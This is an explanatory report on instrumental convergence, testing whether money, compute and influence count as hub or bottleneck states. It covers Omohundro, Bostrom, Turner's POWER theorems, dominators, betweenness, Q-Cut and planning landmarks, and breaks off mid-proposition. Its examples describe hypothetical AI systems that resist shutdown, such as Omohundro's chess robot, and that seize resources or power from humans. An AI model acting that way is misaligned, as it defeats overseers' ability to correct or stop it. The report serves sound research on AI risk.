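# Hub and bottleneck states, and whether money, compute and influence are real examples of them

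## Why some positions are useful for many different goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means serve a wide range of final goals, so agents who want very different things have reason to pursue the same means. For example, someone who does not yet know what they will want next year still has reason to keep some savings and a valid passport. They may end up studying abroad, looking after a parent or opening a shop, and savings would help with any of these. The passport would help only with studying abroad, but it is cheap to keep and slow to replace. A non-refundable flight to Lisbon has almost no value except to someone with plans there. Even savings are of little use to someone who has already decided to join a religious order that forbids property.

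Researchers who think about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) took up the idea because they face a similar uncertainty about what goals a future system will have. If the same intermediate steps serve most goals, they can still predict something about its behaviour. Later work restated the idea with graphs, in which points stand for situations and arrows for possible moves. In such a graph, having savings and a passport looks like a hub, a state from which an agent can reach many different outcomes. It may also be a bottleneck, a state that every path from the starting point to those outcomes must pass through. Mathematicians can prove things about hubs in a graph, but those proofs do not establish whether money, computing power (usually just "compute") and influence are hubs in the real world. A good part of the dispute over power-seeking AI is about that question.

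### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a common set of "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. According to *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the same paper, a system would work to improve itself, make its own goals explicit, act as a rational economic agent, keep its goals from changing, protect itself from destruction, and acquire space, time, free energy and matter. His running example is a robot built only to win at chess. It can't win any more games once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, although nobody gave it a wish to survive.

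The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls some instrumental values convergent because attaining them makes an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The thesis therefore combines a claim about what would help agents with an inference about what they will do. Bostrom lists five convergent values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources.

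He deliberately avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which the argument doesn't require. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, without any urge to file them. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with air travel. Plane passengers buy tickets because they need them to get somewhere, so having a ticket doesn't show that they enjoy buying one.

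Resources appear on both lists, but the kinds of resources differ somewhat. Those in Omohundro's 2008 argument are physical. Omohundro (2013) explicitly mentions money and compute in a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives*, where the chess robot needs computing resources to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Bostrom mentions influence mainly when describing people, who accumulate wealth partly to gain status, friends and influence. He says more about compute. A superintelligence could use extra computing resources to run faster or for longer, or to create more simulated lives and civilizations.

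Physics gives some reason to think that matter and free energy are useful for almost everything, since every physical process uses them. No similar argument applies to money, which is useful only where other people accept it.

Bostrom qualifies his claim about resources by noting that their value depends on what an agent can do with them, which depends on the available technology. An agent that cannot easily acquire resources, or cannot turn raw material into anything useful, may gain too little to justify the effort. The same may be true of an agent that arrives after competitors have taken what there was. He also argues that an agent with a modest goal may still acquire many resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources after making them, in order to check the count again and again. This argument depends heavily on the condition that the extra checking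 doesn't require the agent to give up anything it cares about.

### States, actions and goals in an environment model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, observed that these arguments had until then been purely philosophical, and that some readers found them obvious and others preposterous. A formal model helps because it requires stating what the agent can do and what follows from that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built one in which resources unlock actions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) took the more influential approach in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used the Markov decision process, a standard tool from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards.

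Such a process without its rewards is an environment model: a list of states, a list of actions, and a rule that determines which states can follow each action. A state is one complete situation as the model describes it. It has to be complete because the rule depends only on the present state and the chosen action. If the agent's past borrowing affects what happens next, for example, the debt has to be part of the state. The rule may involve chance, so that an action leads to one state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. If it doesn't, each action can be drawn as an arrow from one state to the next, and the drawing of the whole model is called the state graph.

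A small example, which this report calls the ten-outcome example, has twelve states: a start, a hub and ten outcomes labelled A to J. From the start, one arrow leads to outcome A and another leads to the hub. Nine arrows lead from the hub to outcomes B to J. Each outcome is a final state in which the agent stays, so its only arrow loops back to itself. The agent therefore has a choice only at the start and the hub. In the terms of the earlier case, A might be staying in one's home town with no plans, the hub might be holding savings and a passport, and B to J might be nine different lives that require both.

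A policy is a plan that assigns one action to every state. In the ten-outcome example, one policy is to go from the start to the hub, go from the hub to F, and stay put in each outcome.

So far nothing in the model says what the agent is after. A reward function supplies that by assigning a number to each state, and a different goal means a different set of numbers over the same graph. The agent collects the number of whichever state it is in, at every step. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a factor between 0 and 1 by which reward shrinks with each step of delay. If an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and R is the reward function, the total value of that path is

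R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

An agent with γ near 1 is patient, while one with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the next step. An optimal policy makes this total as large as possible from every state, or as large as possible on average where chance is involved.

Suppose outcome A has reward 0.8, outcome F has reward 1, and every other state, including the start and the hub, has reward 0. The agent reaches A after one step and then collects 0.8 forever, for a total of 0.8γ/(1 − γ). It reaches F through the hub after two steps, for a total of γ²/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the totals are 7.2 for A and 8.1 for F, so the optimal policy goes through the hub. With γ = 0.5 they are 0.8 and 0.5, so the optimal policy goes to A. Below γ = 0.8, the agent is impatient enough to take the lesser outcome because it is nearer, which is one reason the discount rate matters so much to results about hubs.

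This calculation formalizes the example of the passenger with the ticket, because the patient agent goes to the hub even though the hub itself has reward 0.

### A claim about graphs and a claim about the world

Two different claims go by the name of instrumental convergence, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

In a model of an environment, if many outcomes lie behind one state (a hub) and few lie elsewhere, then going to the hub is optimal for a patient agent under most reward functions. For example, if nine of ten outcomes lie behind the hub and all ten are equally likely to have the highest reward, there is a 90% chance that the best outcome lies behind the hub. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for models with certain symmetries. They also defined a measure called POWER, which is how well an optimal agent can do on average from a given state across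 many goals. They state that they make no claims about when power-seeking by large-scale AI systems could become plausible.

The claim that money, compute and influence are hub or bottleneck states is an empirical one. Turner and colleagues use the phrase "money is power" only to illustrate what they mean by power. No state in their proofs represents money, so the proofs would still hold if money were useless.

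The second claim does not follow from the first, because every proof takes its graph as given. If someone draws "has a million dollars" as a point with a hundred arrows, each leading to a different outcome, the theorems will imply that it is useful for most goals, but only because the person who drew the graph assumed that money leads to all those outcomes. Whether the arrows belong there depends on what is for sale, who is willing to sell, and whether the agent is able to buy, just as a passport is a hub only because governments agree to honour it.

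How useful a hub is also depends on what it takes to reach it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, resources are never harmful, because holding more of them can only add to the actions available. This is close to being true by construction. Resources have positive value in the model only if the best strategy open to the agent includes an action that requires them. Outside the model, acquiring a resource takes time, uses up other resources, and may close off options. Benson-Tilsen and Soares deal with part of this through what they call a "cheap lunch", a course of action that ties up some resources for a while but causes no permanent loss, just as a solar panel eventually returns the energy used to make it. Whether earning money or building a data centre is a cheap lunch, and for which goals, is an empirical question.

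A means can help achieve a goal without being the best way to achieve it. In Arbital's example, a traveller could get to San Francisco by paying one seller $20,000 for a plane ticket. That would help, compared with doing nothing, but it is a poor choice if somebody else sells a ticket for $400. To show that most goals favour a particular means, one has to show that no other means does better for most of them. Arbital suggests that this is easy to believe of a general means like "acquire resources" and much harder to believe of a narrow one like "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes".

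Money, compute and influence fall somewhere between those two, and money is probably nearer the pickaxe end than people tend to assume. Arbital considers an unopposed superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It argues that trading with humans and respecting their property would not be a convergent strategy for this agent, since simply taking the matter would yield more paperclips. If that is right, such an agent has little use for money, though matter and energy would still be useful to it. Money would then be a hub for agents weak enough to have to buy what they need, which includes every human and might include many AI systems. So the claim about the world can be true for some resources and agents but not others, even in the same surroundings.

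### Why the argument about AI needs both claims

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument that advanced AI could endanger humanity by seeking power. According to this argument, which covers the period up to 2070, it will become feasible to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Building systems whose goals fit what people want will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, this will grow until humanity has lost all control, and the loss will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad points out that instrumental convergence supports both the prediction that misaligned systems will seek power and the claim that alignment is hard, since it is difficult to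 find useful goals for which power would be worthless.

Nobody can list the goals that future AI systems will have, so a case built on particular goals, such as a liking for paperclips, would convince few people. The formal claim that most reward functions lead through hubs avoids this problem, at least if "most" in the theorem has something to do with the goals that training actually produces. The argument also needs a claim about what the hubs are in the real world. If they were things like reading the documentation or keeping a backup, most goals would still lead through hubs, but nobody would have cause for alarm. The argument works only if the hubs are things that people own or depend on, and if an AI system would gain enough of them to leave people with less.

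Several early objections are best read as disputes about which states are hubs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that Waser (2008) and Hall (2007) expected intelligent systems to behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for most goals too. Tipler argued in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. None of these objections challenges the mathematics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agents in their model do trade and cooperate, but only while this gains them more resources than force or other means would. Their model does not determine how often force would gain more, because that depends on facts about the world.

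Thorstad has no doubt that money would serve many of his goals. He disputes that this shows what an agent will actually do, and above all that it shows an agent will pursue power on a scale that would disempower humanity.

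## What hubs and bottlenecks are in a graph of states

Hubs and bottlenecks are different, although savings can look like both at once. A state that leads to many others can still be easy to avoid, and an unavoidable state can lead to only one other.

### Reach

An exact definition of a hub depends on which final states count as outcomes. A state's reach is the set of outcomes that some path of arrows leads to from that state, and a hub is a state with a large reach. No threshold separates large from small, so most useful statements about hubs compare two states.

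In the ten-outcome example, S is the start, H is the hub, and B1 to B9 are the nine outcomes reached through the hub (previously B to J, relabelled because H now means the hub). S reaches ten outcomes, H reaches nine, and A reaches only itself.

The agent can reach anything from S that it can reach from H, by going to H first, so the number of reachable outcomes never grows along a path. Moving to H rules out one outcome (A), while moving to A rules out the other nine. But only one outcome is a single step from S, while nine are a single step from H. People probably mean this when they say that money gives them options. Someone without savings can often still reach the lives that savings make possible, but has to save first.

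Counting reachable outcomes is less informative when moves are reversible or transitions depend on chance. If an agent can reverse every move before the final one, all the non-final states have the same reach, and we can distinguish them only by counting the outcomes reachable within a fixed number of steps. If any transition with a positive probability counts as an arrow, holding a lottery ticket gives much the same reach as having a fortune. The POWER measure of Turner and colleagues handles both cases better because it accounts for delay and probability, but unlike reach, it requires a goal distribution in addition to the graph.

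Turner and colleagues also distinguish terminal states, such as the ten outcomes, from 1-cycles, where the agent can stay but doesn't have to. If H had a loop back to itself, it would be a 1-cycle, and an agent could keep its savings forever without spending them.

### Unavoidable states

Whether a state is a bottleneck depends on the starting state and the set of outcomes being considered. State b is a bottleneck for a set of outcomes T if every path from the start to any member of T passes through b. The graph theory term for such a state is a dominator. The algorithms paper *Finding Dominators via Disjoint Set Union* (2013) says that a vertex d dominates another vertex n if every path from the start to n contains d, so b is a bottleneck for T exactly when b dominates every member of T. Dominators are best known for their use in optimizing computer code. If every route to an instruction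 passes through an earlier one, a compiler can rely on the earlier one having run.

A quick test is to delete b and its arrows and see what the agent can still reach. Without H, the agent can't reach B1 or the other eight outcomes behind H, but it can still reach A in one step from S. H is therefore a bottleneck for those nine outcomes, but not for all ten.

The start trivially dominates every state, and every state trivially dominates itself. The definition also assumes that every state is reachable from the start. Without that assumption, every state would dominate any unreachable state, because there would be no path to the unreachable state that could serve as a counterexample.

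Every state except the start has one immediate dominator, which is the last unavoidable stop before it. Linking each state to its immediate dominator forms a tree with the start at its root. In the ten-outcome example, A and H are children of S, and B1 to B9 are children of H. If an arrow is added from S to B1, H still reaches nine outcomes but is a bottleneck for only eight, and B1 becomes a child of S.

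A group of states can be unavoidable even if no single state in it is. If an island town has two bridges, neither is a bottleneck, but drivers have to cross one of them to get there. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Finding All Double-Vertex Dominators of a Given Vertex* (2015) covers such cases by defining a set as dominating a target if every path to the target contains at least one member of the set. Claims about money have to be about sets too, because a state is a complete situation and "having a million dollars" describes a huge number of states, which share a bank balance but can differ in everything else.

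### Betweenness

Another measure comes from research on social networks. Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, restated a measure that he had first published in 1977 and that Anthonisse had developed independently in 1971. He wanted to measure a person's potential to control communication. Someone who sits on the shortest path between two others can withhold or distort what passes between them. The betweenness of a point pₖ is

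C_B(pₖ) = Σ gᵢⱼ(pₖ) / gᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j that do not include k

where gᵢⱼ is the number of shortest paths between pᵢ and pⱼ, and gᵢⱼ(pₖ) is the number of those that pass through pₖ. If two people have two equally short connections and pₖ lies on one of them, that pair adds ½ to the score. In a star of five points, where four outer points connect only to the centre, the centre scores 6, one for each pair of outer points. Freeman had proved that only the centre of a star reaches the maximum, which is (n² − 3n + 2)/2 for n points.

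His lines run in both directions, as conversations do, but arrows in a state graph need not. If the lines in the ten-outcome example ran both ways, H would score 54 out of a possible 55, because S and A are the only pair whose shortest path doesn't go through H. Most of those pairs are irrelevant to an agent because it can't get from one state to the other, such as from B1 to B2. If we follow the arrows, H is between only nine pairs, S with each of B1 to B9, so it lies on 9 of the 10 shortest paths from S to an outcome.

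Betweenness, unlike reach, depends on where paths start and what other short routes exist. It also differs from dominance because it counts only shortest paths. A state can lie on every shortest path to an outcome and still be avoidable by a detour one step longer, and adding that detour doesn't change the state's score.

### Where the properties come apart

A few small variations on the ten-outcome example show this. In the first, a corridor, nine outcomes are next to S and the tenth, A, can be reached only through state C. This makes C a bottleneck for A, but C leads nowhere else. A pilot's licence is a bit like this, because everyone who wants to fly airliners needs one and hardly anyone else does.

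In the other variations, H is a wide crossroads that can be bypassed. One way to do this is to add a second crossroads K to the original graph, with an arrow from S to K and arrows from K to all nine outcomes behind H. K can be as close to S as H is, or one step further away. Another way is to leave out K and draw arrows directly from S to all nine outcomes. In the last column of the table, when two shortest paths tie, each counts as half.

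| Graph | State | Outcomes within its reach | Outcomes it is a bottleneck for | Shortest paths from S through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-outcome example | H | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Corridor to A | C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second crossroads, equally near | H | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Second crossroads, one step further | H | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Direct arrows to all nine | H | 9 | 0 | 0 |

H has the same reach in every graph that contains it, but in the last graph an agent that knows which outcome it wants doesn't need to visit H.

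Calling money a hub doesn't imply that agents will need it. If a state is a bottleneck for nine outcomes, an agent that reaches any of them must have passed through that state, however the agent plans. If the state is only a hub, the agent could have passed through it, but whether it did depends on how difficult the other routes are. "Agents will need money" is therefore a claim about bottlenecks, while "money would be useful to agents" is closer to a claim about hubs and is much easier to establish.

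### How reinforcement learning came to search for bottlenecks

Reinforcement learning researchers became interested in bottlenecks as a way to make learning faster. An agent in a maze with ten rooms and one goal gets no reward until it reaches the goal by chance. It would waste less time if it treated doorways as worth reaching. A common way to build this in is with an option, a packaged behaviour that consists of the states where it may begin, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. "Go to the doorway" can be an option. The difficulty is getting the agent to find the doorways without a person pointing them out.

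In *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, McGovern and Barto (2001) looked for states that appear often on successful paths but not on unsuccessful ones. The agent has to complete the task at least once, and typically many more times, before it has enough successful paths to compare. The method also misses any bottleneck that isn't on the way to the current goal.

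*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) instead used the agent's whole record of transitions. Turner and colleagues cite it as an example of finding "convergently instrumental bottleneck states", which connects this literature to the argument about power, although *Q-Cut* was meant only to speed up learning.

Their algorithm turns the record into a graph, with a node for each state the agent has visited and an arc for each transition it has made. The arc from i to j has a capacity, like a pipe, equal to n(i→j)/n(i), the fraction of visits to i after which the agent went on to j. In their experiments, these relative frequencies identified bottlenecks best. Raw counts would give too much weight to the area around the start, where the agent has wandered at random, and equal capacities would ignore how often each transition happens.

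The next step is to choose a source and a target, such as a state in the starting room and the goal. A cut is a set of arcs whose removal leaves no path from the source to the target. The algorithm finds the minimum cut, which is the cut with the smallest total capacity. That capacity equals the largest flow the network could carry from source to target, so standard methods for computing flows can find the minimum cut efficiently.

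A minimum cut divides the states into a set Nₛ on the source's side and a set Nₜ on the target's side. Because it may do no more than slice off a corner, the algorithm also computes a quality score:

Q = |Nₛ| × |Nₜ| / A(Nₛ, Nₜ)

Here |Nₛ| and |Nₜ| are the numbers of states on each side of the cut, and A is the number of arcs between them. Cutting the only arc between two rooms of 50 states each scores 2,500. Cutting two arcs to separate two corner states from the other 98 scores 98. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the state at the far end of each cut arc becomes a subgoal. The agent then learns an option for reaching it by replaying its recorded experience with an artificial reward at the subgoal.

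In the ten-outcome example, a minimum cut finds the hub only when the target stands for many outcomes at once. Suppose the agent has moved at random, so the arc from S to H has capacity 1/2 and each arc out of H has capacity 1/9. With S as the source and B1 as the target, the minimum cut goes through the arc from H to B1, and the algorithm would return B1 itself as the bottleneck. If all nine outcomes are instead connected to one artificial end node, and that node is the target, cutting the arcs out of H means cutting all nine, with a total capacity of 1. Cutting the arc from S to H removes a capacity of only 1/2, so the algorithm returns H.

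Menache and colleagues tested the algorithm on two mazes, each with two rooms. One maze had a single passage between the rooms, and the other had two. The agent started every episode at a random place in the left room and received a reward only at the goal in the right room. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.9. On average over 50 runs, the agent improved noticeably within 2 to 3 episodes and came close to optimal performance within 20 to 30. McGovern and Barto's method had needed about 25 episodes to improve significantly in the one-passage maze. In a larger maze with six rooms, an extended version of the algorithm split the maze at each bottleneck it found and then searched the pieces. It found three bottlenecks on average by the middle of the second episode.

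These results are encouraging for mazes made of rooms and doors, where it is obvious in advance what the algorithm should find. The researchers also chose the source and target with the task in mind. The two-passage maze is more interesting because the cut selects both passages even if the agent has mostly used one. Neither passage is a bottleneck in the strict sense, since the agent can always take the other, but together they dominate the right room.

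### Subgoals without doors

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill Characterization Based on Betweenness*, thought that cutting a graph into regions was an indirect way of finding useful states. In their view a doorway is a good subgoal because it lies between many pairs of places. They scored each state v with a weighted version of Freeman's formula:

Σ (σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ) × wₛₜ, summed over all pairs of other states s and t

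where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and wₛₜ is a weight for how much the pair matters. The weights can reflect a single reward function or a probability distribution over many, so the score can depend on which goals an agent is likely to have. A state becomes a subgoal if it scores higher than its neighbours.

On a grid with two rooms, the subgoals are the two squares on either side of the doorway. An agent crossing between the rooms must pass through the doorway and both of these squares, but the two squares score slightly higher than the doorway because they also lie on some shortest paths within their own rooms.

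In one set of experiments, Şimşek and Barto gave agents 100 different tasks, each with a randomly drawn goal state. The environments were the two-room grid, a grid with a long-range shortcut, and a simulated playroom with a light switch, a bell, a ball, a music button and a toy monkey. One agent had only the basic actions. A second also had skills for reaching the high-betweenness subgoals, and a third had the same number of skills for reaching randomly chosen subgoals. The third agent was a control, since any extra skills might help a little. Random skills helped in some cases, but much less than the betweenness skills. Because the goals varied, these experiments come closer than the Q-Cut mazes to testing whether some states are useful for many goals, although they assume that every state is equally likely to be the goal.

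The method also works in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where nothing looks like a doorway. Şimşek and Barto treated rotated and reflected versions of a board as the same state and counted only paths that ended in a win. The highest-scoring board gave the agent two ways to set up a fork, a position with two threats, only one of which the opponent can block. Nine other high-scoring boards also allowed an immediate fork. According to the same paper, methods that partition the graph fail in this game.

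In another of their grids, each action carried a penalty of 0.001 on light squares and 0.1 on dark ones. The agent could cross the dark squares, but passages of light squares between them still worked as doorways. An algorithm based on betweenness searched for such places using random walks of 40,000 steps. Two earlier methods, which don't take the penalties into account, found fewer than 0.05 subgoals per trial, scattered at random. Many real resources are probably more like the light passages than like a door in a solid wall. A firm could barter for its office furniture, for example, but that would take far too long.

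*Successor Options* (2019) looks for subgoals at typical states in the middle of well-connected regions rather than at bottlenecks, on the grounds that an agent can easily move around the region from there. Such states are arguably closer to hubs, since they are useful because many other states are nearby.

### Landmarks in planning

Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions that reach a goal, applies the bottleneck idea to facts. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point during any plan that solves the task. If the task is to move a package by truck, "the package is in the truck" is a landmark. Facts about the start and the goal are trivially landmarks. If the task has no solution, every fact is a landmark because no plan exists that could avoid it, just as every state would dominate an unreachable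 one.

In a state graph, a landmark corresponds to the set of all states in which the landmark fact is true. This set dominates the goal, meaning that every path from the start to the goal passes through at least one of its states. Two plans can satisfy the same landmark in different states, so "the agent has at least $1,000" is a natural candidate for a landmark even though it doesn't identify a single state.

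Planners also record the order in which landmarks must occur. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) distinguishes a natural ordering, in which one fact must be true at some time before another, from a necessary ordering, in which the first must be true immediately before the second becomes true. For someone opening a shop, the difference is between having had savings at some point and still having them on the day the landlord asks for a deposit. Necessary orderings can also show that an agent needs several things at once, as when a traveller must have both a passport and a ticket immediately before boarding.

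Some planning research from 2025 learns landmarks from earlier tasks that can be reused in new ones, so a planner doesn't have to work them out afresh. *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025), which credits the original idea of landmarks to Porteous, Sebastia and Hoffmann, looks for properties that recur in all the plans that solved earlier problems. In a delivery task, for example, the resulting landmarks can apply to any package, rather than to one particular package as traditional landmarks do. *From domain-landmark graph learning to problem-landmark graph generation* (2025) uses a probabilistic graph of landmarks for a family of tasks. Given a new task, the method works backwards from the goal and fills in the objects involved.

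Learning from past plans saves work, but it weakens the guarantee. A landmark in the strict sense is true at some point in every possible plan, but past plans include only what somebody has tried. Q-Cut has the same limitation. Its graph includes only transitions the agent has already made, so a doorway may look unavoidable just because the agent has never tried the window.

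## When most goals lead through a hub

How useful a hub is, and how many goals make it worth visiting, depend on the number of outcomes reachable from the hub, how patient the agent is, and what the agent might want. Turner and colleagues measure usefulness with POWER, and they prove separate theorems about how many goals favour one action over another. The action that leads to more POWER is usually the one that more goals favour, but there are exceptions even in very small graphs.

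### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, a discount rate γ and a goal distribution D, they define

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value, the largest discounted total that any policy can collect from s under reward function R. E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. The remaining rewards start one step later, so each carries a factor γ, which dividing by γ removes. The remaining weights (1, γ, γ² and so on) add up to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ therefore turns the total into a weighted average of the reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

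For a simple hub the formula reduces to something much shorter. Suppose a state's arrows lead directly to b outcomes and nowhere else, and each outcome's reward is an independent draw that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent goes to the best outcome and stays there. If M is the reward of that outcome, then

V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) = γM + γ²M + γ³M + … = γM/(1 − γ)

The factor in front cancels everything except M, so POWER is the average of M. The probability that all b rewards fall below x is xᵇ, so the average of M is the integral of 1 − xᵇ from 0 to 1, which equals b/(b + 1).

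In the ten-outcome example, H leads directly to nine outcomes, so its POWER is 0.9. A leads only to itself, so its POWER is 0.5. Neither figure depends on γ. Each extra outcome adds less POWER than the one before. A second raises it from 0.5 to about 0.67, while a tenth raises it only from 0.9 to about 0.91.

S can reach more outcomes than H but usually has less POWER. If only the outcomes carry reward, an agent at S effectively gets the larger of R(A) and γM, because the nine outcomes behind H are one step further away. This averages 1/2 + 9γ²/22, which is 0.83 when γ = 0.9 and exceeds H's average of 0.9 only when γ is above about 0.989. So unless an agent is extremely patient, being one step closer to nine outcomes is worth more on average than keeping the tenth available.

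Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as relative. An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. Going to H seeks more POWER than going to A, but moving on from H to B4 lowers POWER from 0.9 to 0.5. Almost every agent eventually gives up its POWER. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, compares this to consumers, who earn money to spend it.

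A patient agent that can move freely between a hub and a neighboring state gains little from being at the hub. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. H has so much more POWER than A because an agent that enters A can't leave.

The definition also assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. Some sequence of choices would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would call that the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent with an astronomical number of actions. Half of them lead to a left-hand state, from which two outcomes are easy to reach. The other half lead to a right-hand state with three outcomes. Two of these each require one particular action, and every other action leads to the third. With uniform rewards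 and a patient agent, the right-hand state has POWER 3/4 and the left-hand state 2/3. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so for that agent the right-hand state is worth only 1/2. The paper includes a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows.

### Empowerment

An older measure of options does without goals altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat an agent's actions as a signal that travels through the environment to the agent's own sensors. They define n-step empowerment as

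max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), taken over all probability distributions of Aⁿ

where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t and Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading afterwards. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions. Information theorists call the maximum the capacity of the channel. It is zero when nothing the agent does affects what it senses. Klyubin and colleagues wanted one quantity to cover the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account, since more of each means more options.

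In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach in n steps, according to the survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013). If the agent can tell all twelve states of the ten-outcome example apart, A has an empowerment of 0 bits and H has log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits. S has 1 bit over one step, because it can reach only A and H, and log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits, over two. S therefore ranks below H over one step and above it over two, much as its POWER exceeds that of H when γ is high enough.

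Turner and colleagues object that empowerment's horizon n is chosen arbitrarily and doesn't depend on the agent's discount rate. In one of their graphs, a state's empowerment alternates as n goes from odd to even, so it never settles on a long-run value. Another pair of graphs works like a restaurant with three starters and three desserts. In one version each starter comes with a fixed dessert, and in the other the diner chooses both freely. Empowerment is the same in both versions at either step, because all three starters and all three desserts are available either way. But a diner who wants the soup from one set menu and the cake from another can get both only under free choice. POWER depends on the whole path, so it is higher under free choice for most goal distributions.

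They concede that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories might handle these cases. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use such a version and still find a gap between influence and getting what one wants. They compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham instead of POWER. This measure combines the probabilities that a person would attain each of a list of candidate goals if they pursued it. If the candidate goals are the ten outcomes, H scores log₂ 9 on this measure too.

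The two scores diverge when many options are irrelevant to every goal on the list. A control panel with a thousand dials that only change the pattern on a screen gives its user very high empowerment but doesn't help most people get anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant built to maximize a person's empowerment can choose such an interface over one that lets the person attain every candidate goal. In their simulations of random one-step environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

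### How many goals go through the hub

The earlier figure of 90% of goals leading through H holds when delay doesn't matter. If delay does matter, and only the outcomes carry reward, going through H is better when R(A) is less than γM. Since R(A) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this has probability γM for any given M. M averages 0.9, so the share of goals that lead through H is 0.9γ.

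Fewer than half of goals lead through H when γ is below 5/9, or about 0.56. At γ = 0.5 the share is 45%, although H's POWER is still 0.9 and A's is still 0.5. POWER measures how well off the agent would be at a state and doesn't include the time it takes to get there.

More generally, if the outcomes behind H are d steps further from S than A is, the share is 0.9γᵈ. In the original graph, d is 1.

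| Discount rate γ | 1 extra step | 2 extra steps | 5 extra steps | 10 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limit) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.99 | 89.1% | 88.2% | 85.6% | 81.4% |
| 0.95 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 69.6% | 53.9% |
| 0.9 | 81.0% | 72.9% | 53.1% | 31.4% |
| 0.8 | 72.0% | 57.6% | 29.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 22.5% | 2.8% | 0.1% |

If each step is a year and γ is 0.95, a ten-year detour that opens up nine of the ten outcomes is worth making for only slightly more than half of goals, and for fewer than a third if γ is 0.9.

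These figures depend on H having no reward of its own. If R(H) is also an independent uniform draw, the agent collects it once on the way through, and the share in the original graph becomes 0.5 + 0.4γ, so most goals favour H for any positive γ. At γ = 0.5, the share rises from 45% to 70%. The accompanying blog post gives a smaller example with one outcome directly available, two more behind a waiting state, and a reward on every state. There, the share of goals that favour waiting rises from a half to two thirds as the agent becomes more patient.

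### What the theorems state

An agent's goals may not come from a uniform distribution, and the choice of distribution matters. On the same graph, a distribution that put all the reward on A would give A the most POWER and send every agent there. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results that cover any goal distribution, by comparing each one with its rearrangements.

A visit distribution lists how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. If e_x is one unit of time in state x, staying at A forever gives e_A/(1 − γ), and going from H to B1 and staying there gives e_H + γe_B1/(1 − γ). F(s) is the set of all visit distributions available from s. F_nd(s) contains only the distributions in F(s) that are each strictly better than all the others for some reward function and discount rate.

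A set X contains a copy of a set X′ if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of X′ into a member of X. The agent can then do everything in X that it can do in X′, with the same timing but in different states.

"Most" refers to a count over permutations. Permuting a reward function reassigns its values among the states, and the function's orbit is the set of all versions this produces. Goal distributions have orbits too. Turner and colleagues write f₁(D) ≥_most f₂(D) if, for every goal distribution D of the relevant kind, at least as many members of its orbit make f₁ larger as make f₂ larger. Ties count for neither side. The results also apply to individual goals, because D can put all its weight on a single reward function. The count gives every permutation equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice.

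Proposition 6.6 is about states. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1

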